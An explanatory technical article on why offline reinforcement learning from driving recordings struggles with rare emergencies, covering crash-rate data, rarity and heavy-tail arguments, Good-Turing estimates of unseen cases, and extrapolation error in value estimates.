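# Offline reinforcement learning and rare driving emergencies: why training from recordings falls short, and when learned driving can be trusted

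## How driving policies are trained, and what an emergency demands of them

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns to make decisions from a fixed set of past experience, without trying anything new while it learns. It is attractive for driverless cars because fleets already collect enormous amounts of driving data, and trial and error on public roads would injure people. But serious emergencies are rare in ordinary traffic, so the data contain few of them, and each one shows only what a single driver did, not what would have happened if the driver had done something else.

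Driverless cars have traditionally used separate programs to perceive the road, predict what others will do, plan a path and control the car. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards single networks that turn sensor input directly into driving actions. In either design, the *policy* is the function that turns what the car perceives into a driving action or a planned path.

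### Situations, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning treats a drive as a sequence of short steps. At each step, the car is in a *situation* (the standard term is "state"), the policy picks an *action*, and the designers' formula returns a number, the *reward*. The car is then in the next situation.

Designers have a lot of freedom in how they define the situation, the action and the reward. *AD4RL* (Lee, Eom and Kwon, 2024), a collection of driving datasets for offline reinforcement learning, describes the situation by the speed, position and lane of every vehicle on the road, though the car observes only the nearest ones. The car's action combines an acceleration with a choice to keep or change lanes, and part of its reward comes from holding a desired speed. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025), from Toyota, uses camera images plus the car's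 own speed and steering angle, and its policy chooses from a fixed list of short paths. The reward falls as the chosen path moves away from an expert driver's, with large penalties for collisions and for leaving the road or the route.

A reward covers one step only, and in driving the harm from a bad action often comes seconds later. Reinforcement learning therefore works with *value*, the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given situation and following the policy from then on:

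$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $\pi$ the policy and $r_t$ the reward $t$ steps later. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways traffic might unfold, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Suppose a collision gives a reward of −100, all other rewards are zero, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per tenth of a second. An action that is certain to lead to a collision 1.5 seconds later then has a value of about −86 at the moment the policy chooses it. Nobody can look up such values for real traffic, so a network learns to predict them, and its prediction is called the *value estimate*.

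### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a dry street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 m ahead. Hard braking slows the car by about 8 m/s every second. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 12.1 m. That leaves 7.9 m for everything that has to happen before braking begins, including detecting the pedestrian and choosing to brake.

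With a delay of 0.5 s, the car travels 6.9 m before it starts to slow, and it stops after 19.0 m, one metre short of the pedestrian. With a delay of 1 s, it travels 13.9 m before it starts to slow, which leaves only 6.1 m for braking. It hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h, with half its initial kinetic energy. The car stops in time only if the delay is less than about 0.57 s.

Speed on the approach matters as much as quick braking. If the car had passed the van at 40 km/h, it would have stopped after 18.8 m with the same 1 s delay. A policy that handles this emergency well may do so because it chose a lower speed before the pedestrian was visible.

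Something similar happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school and was struck by a Waymo driverless car, suffering minor injuries. The Santa Monica Lookout, quoting federal findings, reports clear weather, a dry road and a 25 mph (40 km/h) speed limit. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the car's speed at about 17 mph (27 km/h) before braking and under 6 mph (10 km/h) at contact. A car braking at 8 m/s² slows by that much in about 0.6 s, over about 3 m. Waymo adds that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). That estimate comes from Waymo's own model of a human driver and, as the arithmetic above shows, depends strongly on the delay the model assumes.

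### Emergencies and slower rare situations

An *emergency* is a situation in which serious harm follows within seconds unless the car departs from normal driving. Nobody outside the car can help in that time. According to the NTSB, the federal crash investigators, a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911 after the Santa Monica collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

Many other rare situations leave the car more time, such as when cones close a lane or a police officer waves traffic through a red light. The car can slow down, stop and ask for help, and it mostly needs to understand the scene. Cars still make mistakes in these situations. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that the recall followed several incidents in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Such a mistake can become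 an emergency if the car continues at speed towards people working on the road.

The two kinds of situation differ in how much time they leave for computing. At 50 km/h the car travels another 1.4 m for every extra tenth of a second of computing, which rules out long deliberation about the pedestrian but hardly matters for the cones. Waymo's design seems to reflect this difference. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that the company uses both fast- and slow-thinking AI to predict what other road users will do. A policy can be good at one kind of situation and poor at the other, so a single score for "rare situations" needs to be broken down by kind before anyone relies on it.

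### Four ways to train

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy the actions in recordings of what the car perceived, what the driver did, and what followed. It needs no reward and gives a usable policy quickly, but it also copies the driver's shortcomings. If the people in the recordings took a full second to react to pedestrians behind vans, a perfect copy hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h. The policy may also learn the wrong cue. Noguchi and Yamamoto give the example of a policy that learns to brake at the brake lights of the car in front, when the real reason to brake was the obstacle beyond it. When a pedestrian is behind a van, there may be no car in front to provide that cue.

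Another weakness is drift. Small errors carry the car into positions where no recorded driver ever was, and there the policy has nothing to copy. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations and actions in the training data and those the policy meets or produces in use. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), quantifies the effect. If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations like the recorded ones, and the drive lasts $H$ steps, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. If an expert also labels the situations that the policy itself drives into, it grows only as $H\varepsilon$. For ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, with one error in a thousand, that is 10 against 0.1, leaving aside a constant. These are worst-case bounds, and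 real policies often do better, but the gap exists because the low error rate no longer applies after the first mistake.

*Offline reinforcement learning* also uses recordings, but it adds a reward to every step and learns values, which gives it a way to improve on the drivers. If some drivers braked after half a second and others after a full second, the value estimates reflect the difference in outcome, and the policy can prefer the earlier braking. It can do this only where the recordings contain both. Levine and colleagues place exploration outside the scope of an offline algorithm, so if the data contain no example of a good outcome, the algorithm may have no way of finding it. They also describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the car had swerved. Where no recorded driver swerved, the value of swerving is a guess,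 and such guesses tend to be too high. The data's *support* is the set of situations and actions that the recordings contain often enough to learn from.

"Offline" means that training involves no new trials, and the data need not come from a road. Noguchi and Yamamoto made their fixed dataset in a photorealistic simulator by running imitation-trained policies with random noise added to their paths, along with a policy that chose entirely at random. Their data therefore include collisions and many different actions. No operator could collect such data on a public street, and good results from them are little evidence of how well a policy would learn from ordinary road recordings.

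In *reinforcement learning in simulation*, the policy drives in a virtual world, crashes, and adjusts. It can meet the pedestrian ten thousand times, brake early in some trials and late in others, swerve in a few, and learn from each simulated outcome. Xu and colleagues note that training often takes millions of interactions and that a policy may lose much of its skill when it moves from the simulator to the road. The simulator also needs other road users, which can, for example, be replayed from recordings or controlled by copies of the policy itself (self-play).

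Much current work mixes these methods. Xu and colleagues see imitation as the way to start a policy off and reinforcement learning as the way to refine it. An early large example, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), combined imitation with simple rewards to train a policy on over 100,000 miles of urban driving. Imitation alone did well on easy scenes. Adding rewards cut failures on the hardest scenes by over 38 per cent, but more than half of the failures remained. *PerlAD* (2026) uses imitation to choose the path and reinforcement learning to choose the speed. The trial and error takes place in a simplified simulation built from recordings, which models geometry but skips the computationally demanding rendering of camera images. On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, PerlAD's driving score was 10.29 per cent higher than that of the previous end-to-end reinforcement learning method.

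| Way to train | What it needs | Does the policy see the results of its own actions in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Recordings of good driving | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Recordings with their outcomes, and a reward; preferably different actions in similar situations | No, only the results of the recorded actions |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | A simulator with believable road users, a reward, and a lot of computing | Yes, as the simulator computes them |
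| Mixtures | Recordings and a reward, usually with a simulator | Usually, in the simulated part |

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

The question in the table's last column also applies to tests of the finished policy. In an *open-loop* test, the car follows the recorded path whatever the policy proposes, and the score measures how closely the proposal matches what the human did. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's own actions change what happens next.

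Open-loop scores can be badly wrong about safety. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by the organisers of a driving challenge, gives the example of a car recorded driving at 100 km/h. A policy that stays in its lane at 70 km/h is safe, but its path is on average 18.75 m from the recorded one. A policy that keeps its speed and swerves 1.8 m off the road is only 0.90 m away on average, so it looks about twenty times better if distance is the only measure. The problem is worse in the case of the pedestrian and the van, because if the recorded driver braked late, a policy that braked in time would score worse for doing so. Closed-loop tests avoid this problem, and policies trained offline need them as much as any other. Lee and colleagues tested theirs only in a simulator because they judged the existing methods for rating a policy from recordings too unreliable.

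Researchers often compare planners using nuPlan, which *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes. It combines 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a simulator for open-loop and closed-loop tests. The drivers were told to drive safely, and the data include no driving at night or in heavy rain. Simulated cars can react to the policy's car, but pedestrians only repeat their recorded movements.

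*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced InterPlan, a harder set of 80 unusual scenes made by adding obstacles, pedestrians, traffic or new destinations to nuPlan scenes. The best planner in the original comparison, PDM-Closed, scored 92 out of 100 on common nuPlan scenes and 42 on InterPlan. None of the five learned planners scored above 25 on InterPlan. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) extends the set with 80 more scenes.

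It is easy to read too much into those numbers. PDM-Closed runs on hand-written rules, so both rule-based and learned planners did badly in the unusual scenes. A planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero for the scene, just like one that causes a crash. Most of InterPlan covers slower situations, such as construction zones, accident sites and lane changes. Only ten scenes have a jaywalking pedestrian, who always leaves the planner time to react. A simple formula for following a lane at a safe distance got the best score on those ten, 66.

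### Does rarity defeat learning, or only learning from recordings?

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the root cause of the safety problem is that dangerous events are rare and driving situations can differ in a huge number of ways. A pedestrian may be a child or an adult, the road wet or dry, the next lane empty or full. Each combination is rarer than the general type of situation. Such situations make up the *tail*, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for much of the risk.

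One could conclude from this that the problem lies in learning itself. Every learner needs examples, and a simulator offers only emergencies that its makers thought of or that a model generated from the same recordings, which contain few of them. On this view, practice in simulation moves the gap in the data into the simulator, where it is harder to see.

The other reading is that emergencies are rare in the data because of how the data are collected. A fleet meets the pedestrian only as often as one appears in traffic, and Hallgarten and colleagues point out that recording an emergency stop for a child running into the street would be dangerous and unethical. A simulator can produce such scenes as often as needed without endangering anyone. Levine and colleagues took the popularity of simulator training as a sign of what offline reinforcement learning could not yet do, which fits this reading.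 The InterPlan scores can't be used to tell which reading is right, because the learned planners tested there had trained on nuPlan's recordings and had never practised on the new kind of scene.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If the problem lies only in the recordings, a policy that has practised many simulated emergencies should also cope with kinds it never trained on, and should still do so on real roads. If emergencies are too rare to learn from whatever the training method, the policy will get better at the kinds it practised but keep failing at the others.

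## Counting the emergencies in the recordings and estimating what is missing

To determine whether the rarity of emergencies prevents learning in general or only learning from recordings, we first need to know how many emergencies the recordings contain. Public counts come mainly from naturalistic driving studies, in which volunteers drive as usual while cameras and sensors in the car record continuously.

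### Crashes and near-crashes per million miles

The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) followed more than 3,500 drivers in six US states. *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*, a summary from the US Transportation Research Board, reports 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes over about 35 million miles. That is about 44 crashes and 77 near-crashes per million miles.

Both figures depend heavily on definitions. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, explain that a SHRP 2 crash is any contact with another object at any speed, so clipping a kerb in a tight turn counts. In a near-crash, somebody has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash, often with two seconds or less to respond. A near-crash leaves no damage to measure, and people who watch the same video can disagree about how serious it was. *Dynamic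 road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* adds that researchers using different thresholds get different counts from the same recordings. One method it lists requires some sideways acceleration and a deceleration of only 1.5 m/s², about a fifth of the deceleration in hard braking.

Anyone counting emergencies for training should therefore grade near-crashes by severity. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) graded 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by hand and found that the moderate and severe ones could stand in for crashes in risk studies.

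Researchers' search methods also miss some events. According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, a dozen algorithms scanned 5.5 million trips for signs such as hard braking, and people then checked the flagged events. A policy should learn from a driver who slowed down before passing the parked van and then needed only gentle braking when the pedestrian appeared, but the algorithms would probably not flag that event.

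*Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study* (Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) gives more detailed rates. It uses a later release of the data, with 4,818 near-crashes in 22.3 million miles from four age groups, or 216 per million miles. This rate is nearly three times the TRB figure. The mix of ages differs, but most of the gap must come from events added after the first count, because the later release has more near-crashes from fewer miles.

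Drivers aged 35 to 54 were at fault in 103.2 near-crashes and 3.9 crashes per million miles. Drivers over 70 were at fault in fewer near-crashes (73.0) but many more crashes (23.1), so a policy that copies recorded drivers depends a good deal on who those drivers were. The table uses the rates for the 35 to 54 group, and its last row adds an invented scenario class that occurs once in 10 million miles.

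| Type of at-fault near-crash | Per million miles | Expected in 100,000 miles | Expected in 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 72.5 | 7.3 | 14,500 |
| Intersection | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2,380 |
| Side-swipe | 8.0 | 0.8 | 1,600 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 5.1 | 0.5 | 1,020 |
| Road departure | 2.5 | 0.25 | 500 |
| Head-on | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Invented scenario class | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 |

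The count in the pedestrian row is too low because Seacrist and colleagues left out near-crashes in which the other person made the obvious error. That would exclude many cases of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

### What Waymo's 0.03 per cent means

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built *WOD-E2E*, a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 short driving segments chosen because they are unusual. They tested their selection method on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Hand-written rules and an AI model that interprets images picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers kept roughly 30 per cent of those, or 0.03 per cent of the total, which is about one mile in 3,000.

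This figure covers more than emergencies, because the dataset's 11 categories include construction zones, special vehicles and lane changes as well as pedestrians and cars cutting in. Each segment lasts 20 seconds, which at 25 mph is 0.14 miles. If the selected miles consist of such segments, there are about 2,000 segments per million miles, roughly twenty times the near-crash rate of drivers aged 35 to 54. Most segments therefore probably show rare situations that left time to react.

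Xu, Lin and colleagues also introduced a different way to score a policy on these scenes. Human experts rated three possible five-second paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and a policy scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one. This is fairer than measuring the distance to the path one driver took, but it is still an open-loop test.

### Twenty cases are fewer than they sound

A developer might have 100,000 miles of fleet recordings, about the amount used in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. The expected number of cases of the invented class in the table's last row would then be 0.01, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the recordings contain none. The developer would need about 30 million miles for a 95 per cent chance of at least one case. In 200 million miles, the expected number is about 20.

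Those 20 cases differ from one another. Suppose 30 per cent happen at night, 10 per cent in rain, and five road layouts are equally common. The expected number of cases at night, in rain, on one particular layout is 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 / 5 = 0.12, so the recordings most likely contain none.

The drivers' actions vary much less. In the near-crashes that Seacrist and colleagues studied, 73 per cent of drivers only braked and 23 per cent braked and steered. If the proportions are the same here, about 15 of the 20 drivers only braked, about 5 braked and steered, and perhaps one did something else. A value estimate for steering without braking would then be based on one example or none.

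### The curse of rarity

Even the emergencies that are in the data may have little effect on training. Liu and Feng stated this problem mathematically in a 2024 version of their argument. A neural network learns from a *gradient*, the direction in which to change its internal numbers (its weights) to do better. Training software estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples. If one example in a million is safety-critical and a batch has 512 examples, only about one batch in 2,000 contains a safety-critical example.

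Suppose a share $\rho$ of the examples is safety-critical, and the gradients from all the ordinary examples average out to zero. Dropping the ordinary examples then leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it removes the random variation they add. The theorem compares the variance of the two estimates:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$$

With $\rho = 10^{-6}$, including the ordinary examples makes the variance at least a million times larger. If $\rho$ is ten times smaller, the variance is ten times larger. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in $1/\rho$.

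The factor $1/\rho$ also relies on the assumption that a typical ordinary example produces as large a gradient as a safety-critical one. Liu and Feng consider this most plausible early in training, when the weights are still close to random. Once a network handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples should produce only small gradients, and the noise should shrink.

The theorem is a reason to train on safety-critical examples alone, but someone has to decide which examples are safety-critical. Liu and Feng argue that the network needs near-misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what avoids a crash. Even a recording of a crash may include a long stretch before anything critical happens.

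The problem gets worse as driving improves, because a safer policy produces fewer safety-critical events to learn from. Liu and Feng also say that the exact shape of the tail is not essential to the problem.

### Why a case ten times rarer may need a hundred times more training

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a reason why ordinary driving might keep producing noisy corrections even after a network has learned it. Often several actions are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a recording shows only one of them. Even if the network correctly gives left and right a 50 per cent chance each, a recording of a car passing on the left still shifts it towards left, and a recording of a car passing on the right shifts it back.

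Their post analyses a simplified learning problem. Nine in ten examples belong to one common type, which has two equally correct answers. The rest belong to rare types, each with a single correct answer. Training uses plain gradient descent, with one example per step.

If a rare type makes up a share $p$ of the examples, it appears about $pT$ times in $T$ steps. Each appearance pushes the relevant weight in the same direction, so the useful signal is proportional to $pT$.

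Meanwhile the common examples push at random. Their pushes cancel on average, but like a series of coin tosses they leave a typical total proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. If the input has $d$ dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each random push falls in the direction that matters for the rare type. The noise is therefore about $\sqrt{T/d}$, and

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{Td}$$

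To learn the rare type reliably, this ratio must be at least about 1, which gives

$$T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $p = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives 10 million steps, in which the rare type appears 100 times. If the type is ten times rarer, the network needs a hundred times more training (a billion steps) and ten times more examples of that type (1,000). The formula matters only if $d$ is smaller than $1/p$, because otherwise it gives fewer steps than the expected wait for a single example.

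### From one rare case to a whole tail

The next question is how fast a policy improves when it faces many rare types at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rank the types from most to least common and assume the type at rank $i$ has probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. The closer $\beta$ is to 1, the heavier the tail, so very rare types make up more of the total.

Suppose the network has learned every type up to rank $i$ and fails on the rest. The share of examples it fails on, $\varepsilon$, is the sum of the remaining probabilities, which is proportional to $i^{1-\beta}$. Solving for $i$ and substituting gives the probability of the next type to learn:

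$$i\propto\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta-1)},\qquad p_i\propto i^{-\beta}\propto\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$$

Putting this into $1/(d\,p^2)$ gives the number of steps:

$$T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}}$$

At $\beta = 1.25$, the exponent $2\beta/(\beta-1)$ is 2.5/0.25 = 10. The error then falls as $T^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times as much training. At $\beta = 2$, the exponent is 4, and halving the error takes 16 times as much.

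Noise causes only part of this slowness. A learner that needed just one example of each type would still need about $1/p$ steps. At $\beta = 1.25$ its error would fall as $T^{-0.2}$, and halving it would take 32 times as much data. Better training methods might remove the rest of the factor of 1,024, but the factor of 32 comes from rarity alone and applies to any learner that must see each type before it can handle it.

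### How far the argument applies to driving

The network in this argument has a single hidden layer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks do worse. They expect larger batches to behave similarly. Their derivation does not cover optimisers that adapt the size of each step, or the usual practice of taking smaller steps towards the end of training, both of which could change how much noise builds up. It is also unclear what $d$ should be for a large network that processes images from several cameras.

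The correct answers for the rare types are also arbitrary, so learning one does not help with the others. In traffic, however, a policy that has learned to brake for a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van has probably learned something about one stepping out from behind a lorry. If so, there are far fewer separate things to learn than there are situations.

The noise in the argument comes from imitating drivers. A policy trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have to reproduce a driver's arbitrary choice between left and right, because two equally safe actions have about the same value. Its value estimates are also noisy, since the same action can be followed by different traffic, but the formula was not derived for that kind of noise. For offline reinforcement learning, the factor of a hundred is best treated as a warning, but the lack of examples is just as much of a problem as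 it is for imitation.

The exponent of 0.1 doesn't come from driving data either. The post compares it with the exponent for language models, which it says is below 0.1. That figure describes average error in predicting text, whereas $\varepsilon$ is the share of situations a policy has not learned. The post also doesn't measure $\beta$ for traffic. If $\beta$ were 1.5, the exponent would be 0.17, and halving the error would take 64 times as much training instead of 1,024. The authors also have an interest in the conclusion, because their company, Mobileye, develops self-driving systems and promotes its own automated search for classes of failure as an alternative to collecting more data.

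### What happens when driving models get more data

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how a real driving model improves. They trained 84 networks, each with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, to predict how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would move. Their data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers.

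They found that the prediction error $L$ fell steadily as they increased the computing $C$ used for training, with larger networks and more examples. A power law plus a constant fitted the results best:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty$$

Here $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is the error that remains no matter how much computing is added. Some of that error may come from behaviour that nobody could predict, but Baniodeh and colleagues think the more likely causes are the limited amount of data, the overlap between training examples and the simple description of each scene.

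They also turned the networks into driving policies and tested them in closed-loop simulation. The number of failed scenarios fell as training compute grew. A scenario counted as a failure if the policy collided or if it got much further or less far along the route than the human driver had, so the result only partly measures safety. The researchers caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing budgets to show that the improvement follows a power law.

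This is consistent with the pessimistic argument because the two are about different quantities. A class of emergency that occurs once every 10 million miles on average would be expected 0.56 times in 5.6 million miles, with a 57 per cent chance of no cases. Baniodeh and colleagues note that ordinary behaviour such as driving straight makes up most of their data. Average error can therefore keep falling while the policy learns nothing about that class.

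*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found gains from more data, in imitation-trained networks that go directly from camera images to driving. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises these gains as roughly log-linear in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, meaning that each doubling of the data improved performance by about the same amount.

Changing which driving goes into the training set may be more effective. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a study by Zheng and colleagues, with 30,000 hours of driving in 23 types of scenario, in which performance improved markedly when rare scenarios made up more of the data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding scenarios at random. This approach helps only with scenarios that somebody has already recorded and recognised as rare.

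### Kinds of emergency that nobody has recorded

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used two imaginary worlds to show why the number of kinds of unsafe surprise matters. In both, a car meets one every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles.

In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. The developers see each kind about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. In the other world there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. The developers again see about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, so they cover only about 1 per cent of the kinds that exist. After the developers fix all of these, the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every 1.00 million.

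In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his own summary of this heavy-tail argument, Koopman concludes that repeatedly driving a car and fixing its failures might never make it safe enough, and that cars also need a way to detect when they face something new. The argument shows what a heavy tail would do but doesn't establish that real traffic has one. The slide that introduces it has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

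In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that a new situation can consist entirely of familiar parts. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop and then go once the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns it round. The number of such combinations is practically unlimited.

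### Estimating how much is still new

A developer can estimate which of Koopman's worlds is more like their own data with a method from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) illustrates the problem by drawing coloured balls from an urn and asking how likely the next ball is to have a colour not yet drawn. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives a version of the estimate that divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of draws.

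Suppose a developer has recorded 10,000 emergencies and sorted them into kinds, and 1,200 of them are the only example of their kind. Then

$$P(\text{next one is of a new kind})\approx\frac{1{,}200}{10{,}000}=12\%$$

This is because, for 1,200 of the 10,000 recorded emergencies, the other 9,999 include none of the same kind. The next emergency should have about the same chance, 12%, of being a kind missing from the recordings.

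The method distinguishes the two worlds in Koopman's example, even though both have the same number of surprises per mile. With 100 kinds seen about ten times each, almost none will have appeared just once, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99 per cent.

It also gives the rate at which a fleet would meet new kinds of emergency. If emergencies occur about as often as at-fault near-crashes among drivers aged 35 to 54, roughly 100 per million miles, then 10,000 emergencies represent about 100 million miles of driving. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would meet about 100 emergencies a week, and about 12 of them would be of a new kind.

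The method works fairly well on text. *Forking* (2026) compared the method's estimates with how often a word or symbol followed a context for the first time, and the estimates were 86 to 94 per cent of the true rate. If an estimate of 12 per cent were too low by the same proportion, the true rate would be 13 or 14 per cent. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) calls the method a standard tool but notes that users have to choose between somewhat arbitrary variants.

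Sampling is a bigger problem for driving. The estimate assumes that the next emergency comes from the same mixture as the recorded ones. If a fleet moves from Phoenix to a city with snow, the 12 per cent no longer applies. The estimate also treats several emergencies from one storm as separate draws, although they share a cause, which makes the data look more complete than they are.

The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides emergencies into kinds. With the seven types that Seacrist and colleagues used, 10,000 emergencies would contain many examples of each, and the estimate would be zero. If a kind also specified the pedestrian's age and clothing, the light, the weather and the road layout, almost every emergency would be unique, and the estimate would be close to 100 per cent. A figure such as 12 per cent therefore means little without the list of kinds used to calculate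 it.

The most useful way to sort emergencies into kinds is to group two together if a policy that has learned to handle one also handles the other. The colour of a pedestrian's coat should then make no difference, but whether the pedestrian is a child or an adult might, if the policy predicts children's and adults' movements differently.

### A new kind need not be a failure

The main reply to the heavy-tail argument is that a policy can cope with situations it never saw. Liu and Feng point out that people usually learn to drive in under 100 hours, far too little time to meet most emergencies. They suggest that models with broader knowledge, such as those trained on large amounts of text and images, might fill some of the gaps. Driving data also provide modest evidence. Baniodeh and colleagues found that networks trained only on the movements of other road users could predict how Waymo's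 own car would move. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving. This is a promising sign that skills transfer, but the researchers measured it on average driving, and all the recordings came from the same fleet.

Koopman agrees that people cope with novelty. He attributes this partly to an understanding of the world that lets them reason beyond their experience. They also notice when something feels wrong and slow down to gain time. He doubts that current machine learning has a comparable ability. Slowing down helps less in an emergency than in rare situations that develop more slowly.

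Safety depends on the share of emergencies that are of a new kind, multiplied by the share of those that the policy gets wrong. If 12 per cent are new and the policy handles 95 per cent of those, failures on new kinds make up 0.6 per cent of all emergencies. If it handles only half, the figure is 6 per cent. The Good-Turing method estimates the share that are new. To estimate the share of new ones the policy gets wrong, a developer can leave whole kinds of emergency out of training and then test the policy on them in closed loop.

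## How value estimates go wrong when a policy learns only from recordings

A policy trained by offline reinforcement learning can choose any available action, including ones that no recorded driver took. The recordings contain no outcomes for those actions, so the data can't correct the network's estimates of their value. The usual way of learning values tends to select estimates that are too high and then base other estimates on them.

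### How one estimate is built from the next

Most methods train the value network on one recorded step at a time, bringing its estimate $Q(s,a)$ close to a target:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The target is the reward $r$ for this step plus the network's own estimate for the best action in the next situation, $s'$, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The best action is chosen from all those the policy could take, including those absent from the recordings. If there are too many actions to compare, a second network learns to propose the one with the highest estimate, which has much the same effect.

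With this target, a policy can combine parts of different drives. Kumar (2019), in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, contrasts it with methods that copy recorded behaviour, which stay close to the best single drive in the data. If one driver approached the van slowly and another approached fast but braked early, a policy can learn to approach slowly and brake early, although neither driver did both. The drawback is that the network trains partly on its own estimates.

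### The swerve that nobody tried

Suppose the recordings contain many examples of drivers braking hard for pedestrians who step out from behind vans, and braking in that situation has a value of −5. No driver in the recordings swerved into oncoming traffic, which would have a true value of −100. The network still estimates a value for swerving, say +5, perhaps because the most similar actions in its training data are lane changes on clear roads, which went well.

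The maximum is now +5, so the policy swerves. If the previous step had no reward, its target is 0.99 × 5 = +4.95, when it should be 0.99 × (−5) = −4.95. Further training carries the error back to earlier steps. At ten decisions a second, the encounter with the pedestrian still adds 4.5 points to the value estimate one second earlier, when it should subtract 4.5. Meeting a pedestrian then appears slightly better than not meeting one, so slowing down before passing the van doesn't raise the estimated value.

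A guess lower than +5 can also cause this error. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, analysed the simple case in which a table holds a separate value for every action in every situation. An action missing from the recordings keeps the value it had before training. If that value is zero, swerving looks 5 points better than braking. The error is especially likely in emergencies because even the best recorded action has a poor value, so an uninformed guess compares well. Capping the estimates at the highest possible total reward wouldn't help, because 0 and +5 are both plausible values.

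Fujimoto and colleagues use the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic value estimates of situations and actions that are missing from the data. Estimates can be too low or too high, but the policy chooses the actions whose estimates are too high and ignores the others. They also describe two related problems. If the data contain only a few examples of an action, the recorded outcomes may not be typical. Training also fits common situations best, so estimates can be poor even for recorded emergencies.

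### Why a trial would correct the guess

In a simulator, the policy would swerve, crash and receive −100. The network would then lower its estimate for swerving, and the policy would go back to braking. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful here, because they lead the policy to try unfamiliar actions. Fixed recordings contain no such crash to learn from, however many times the network trains on them.

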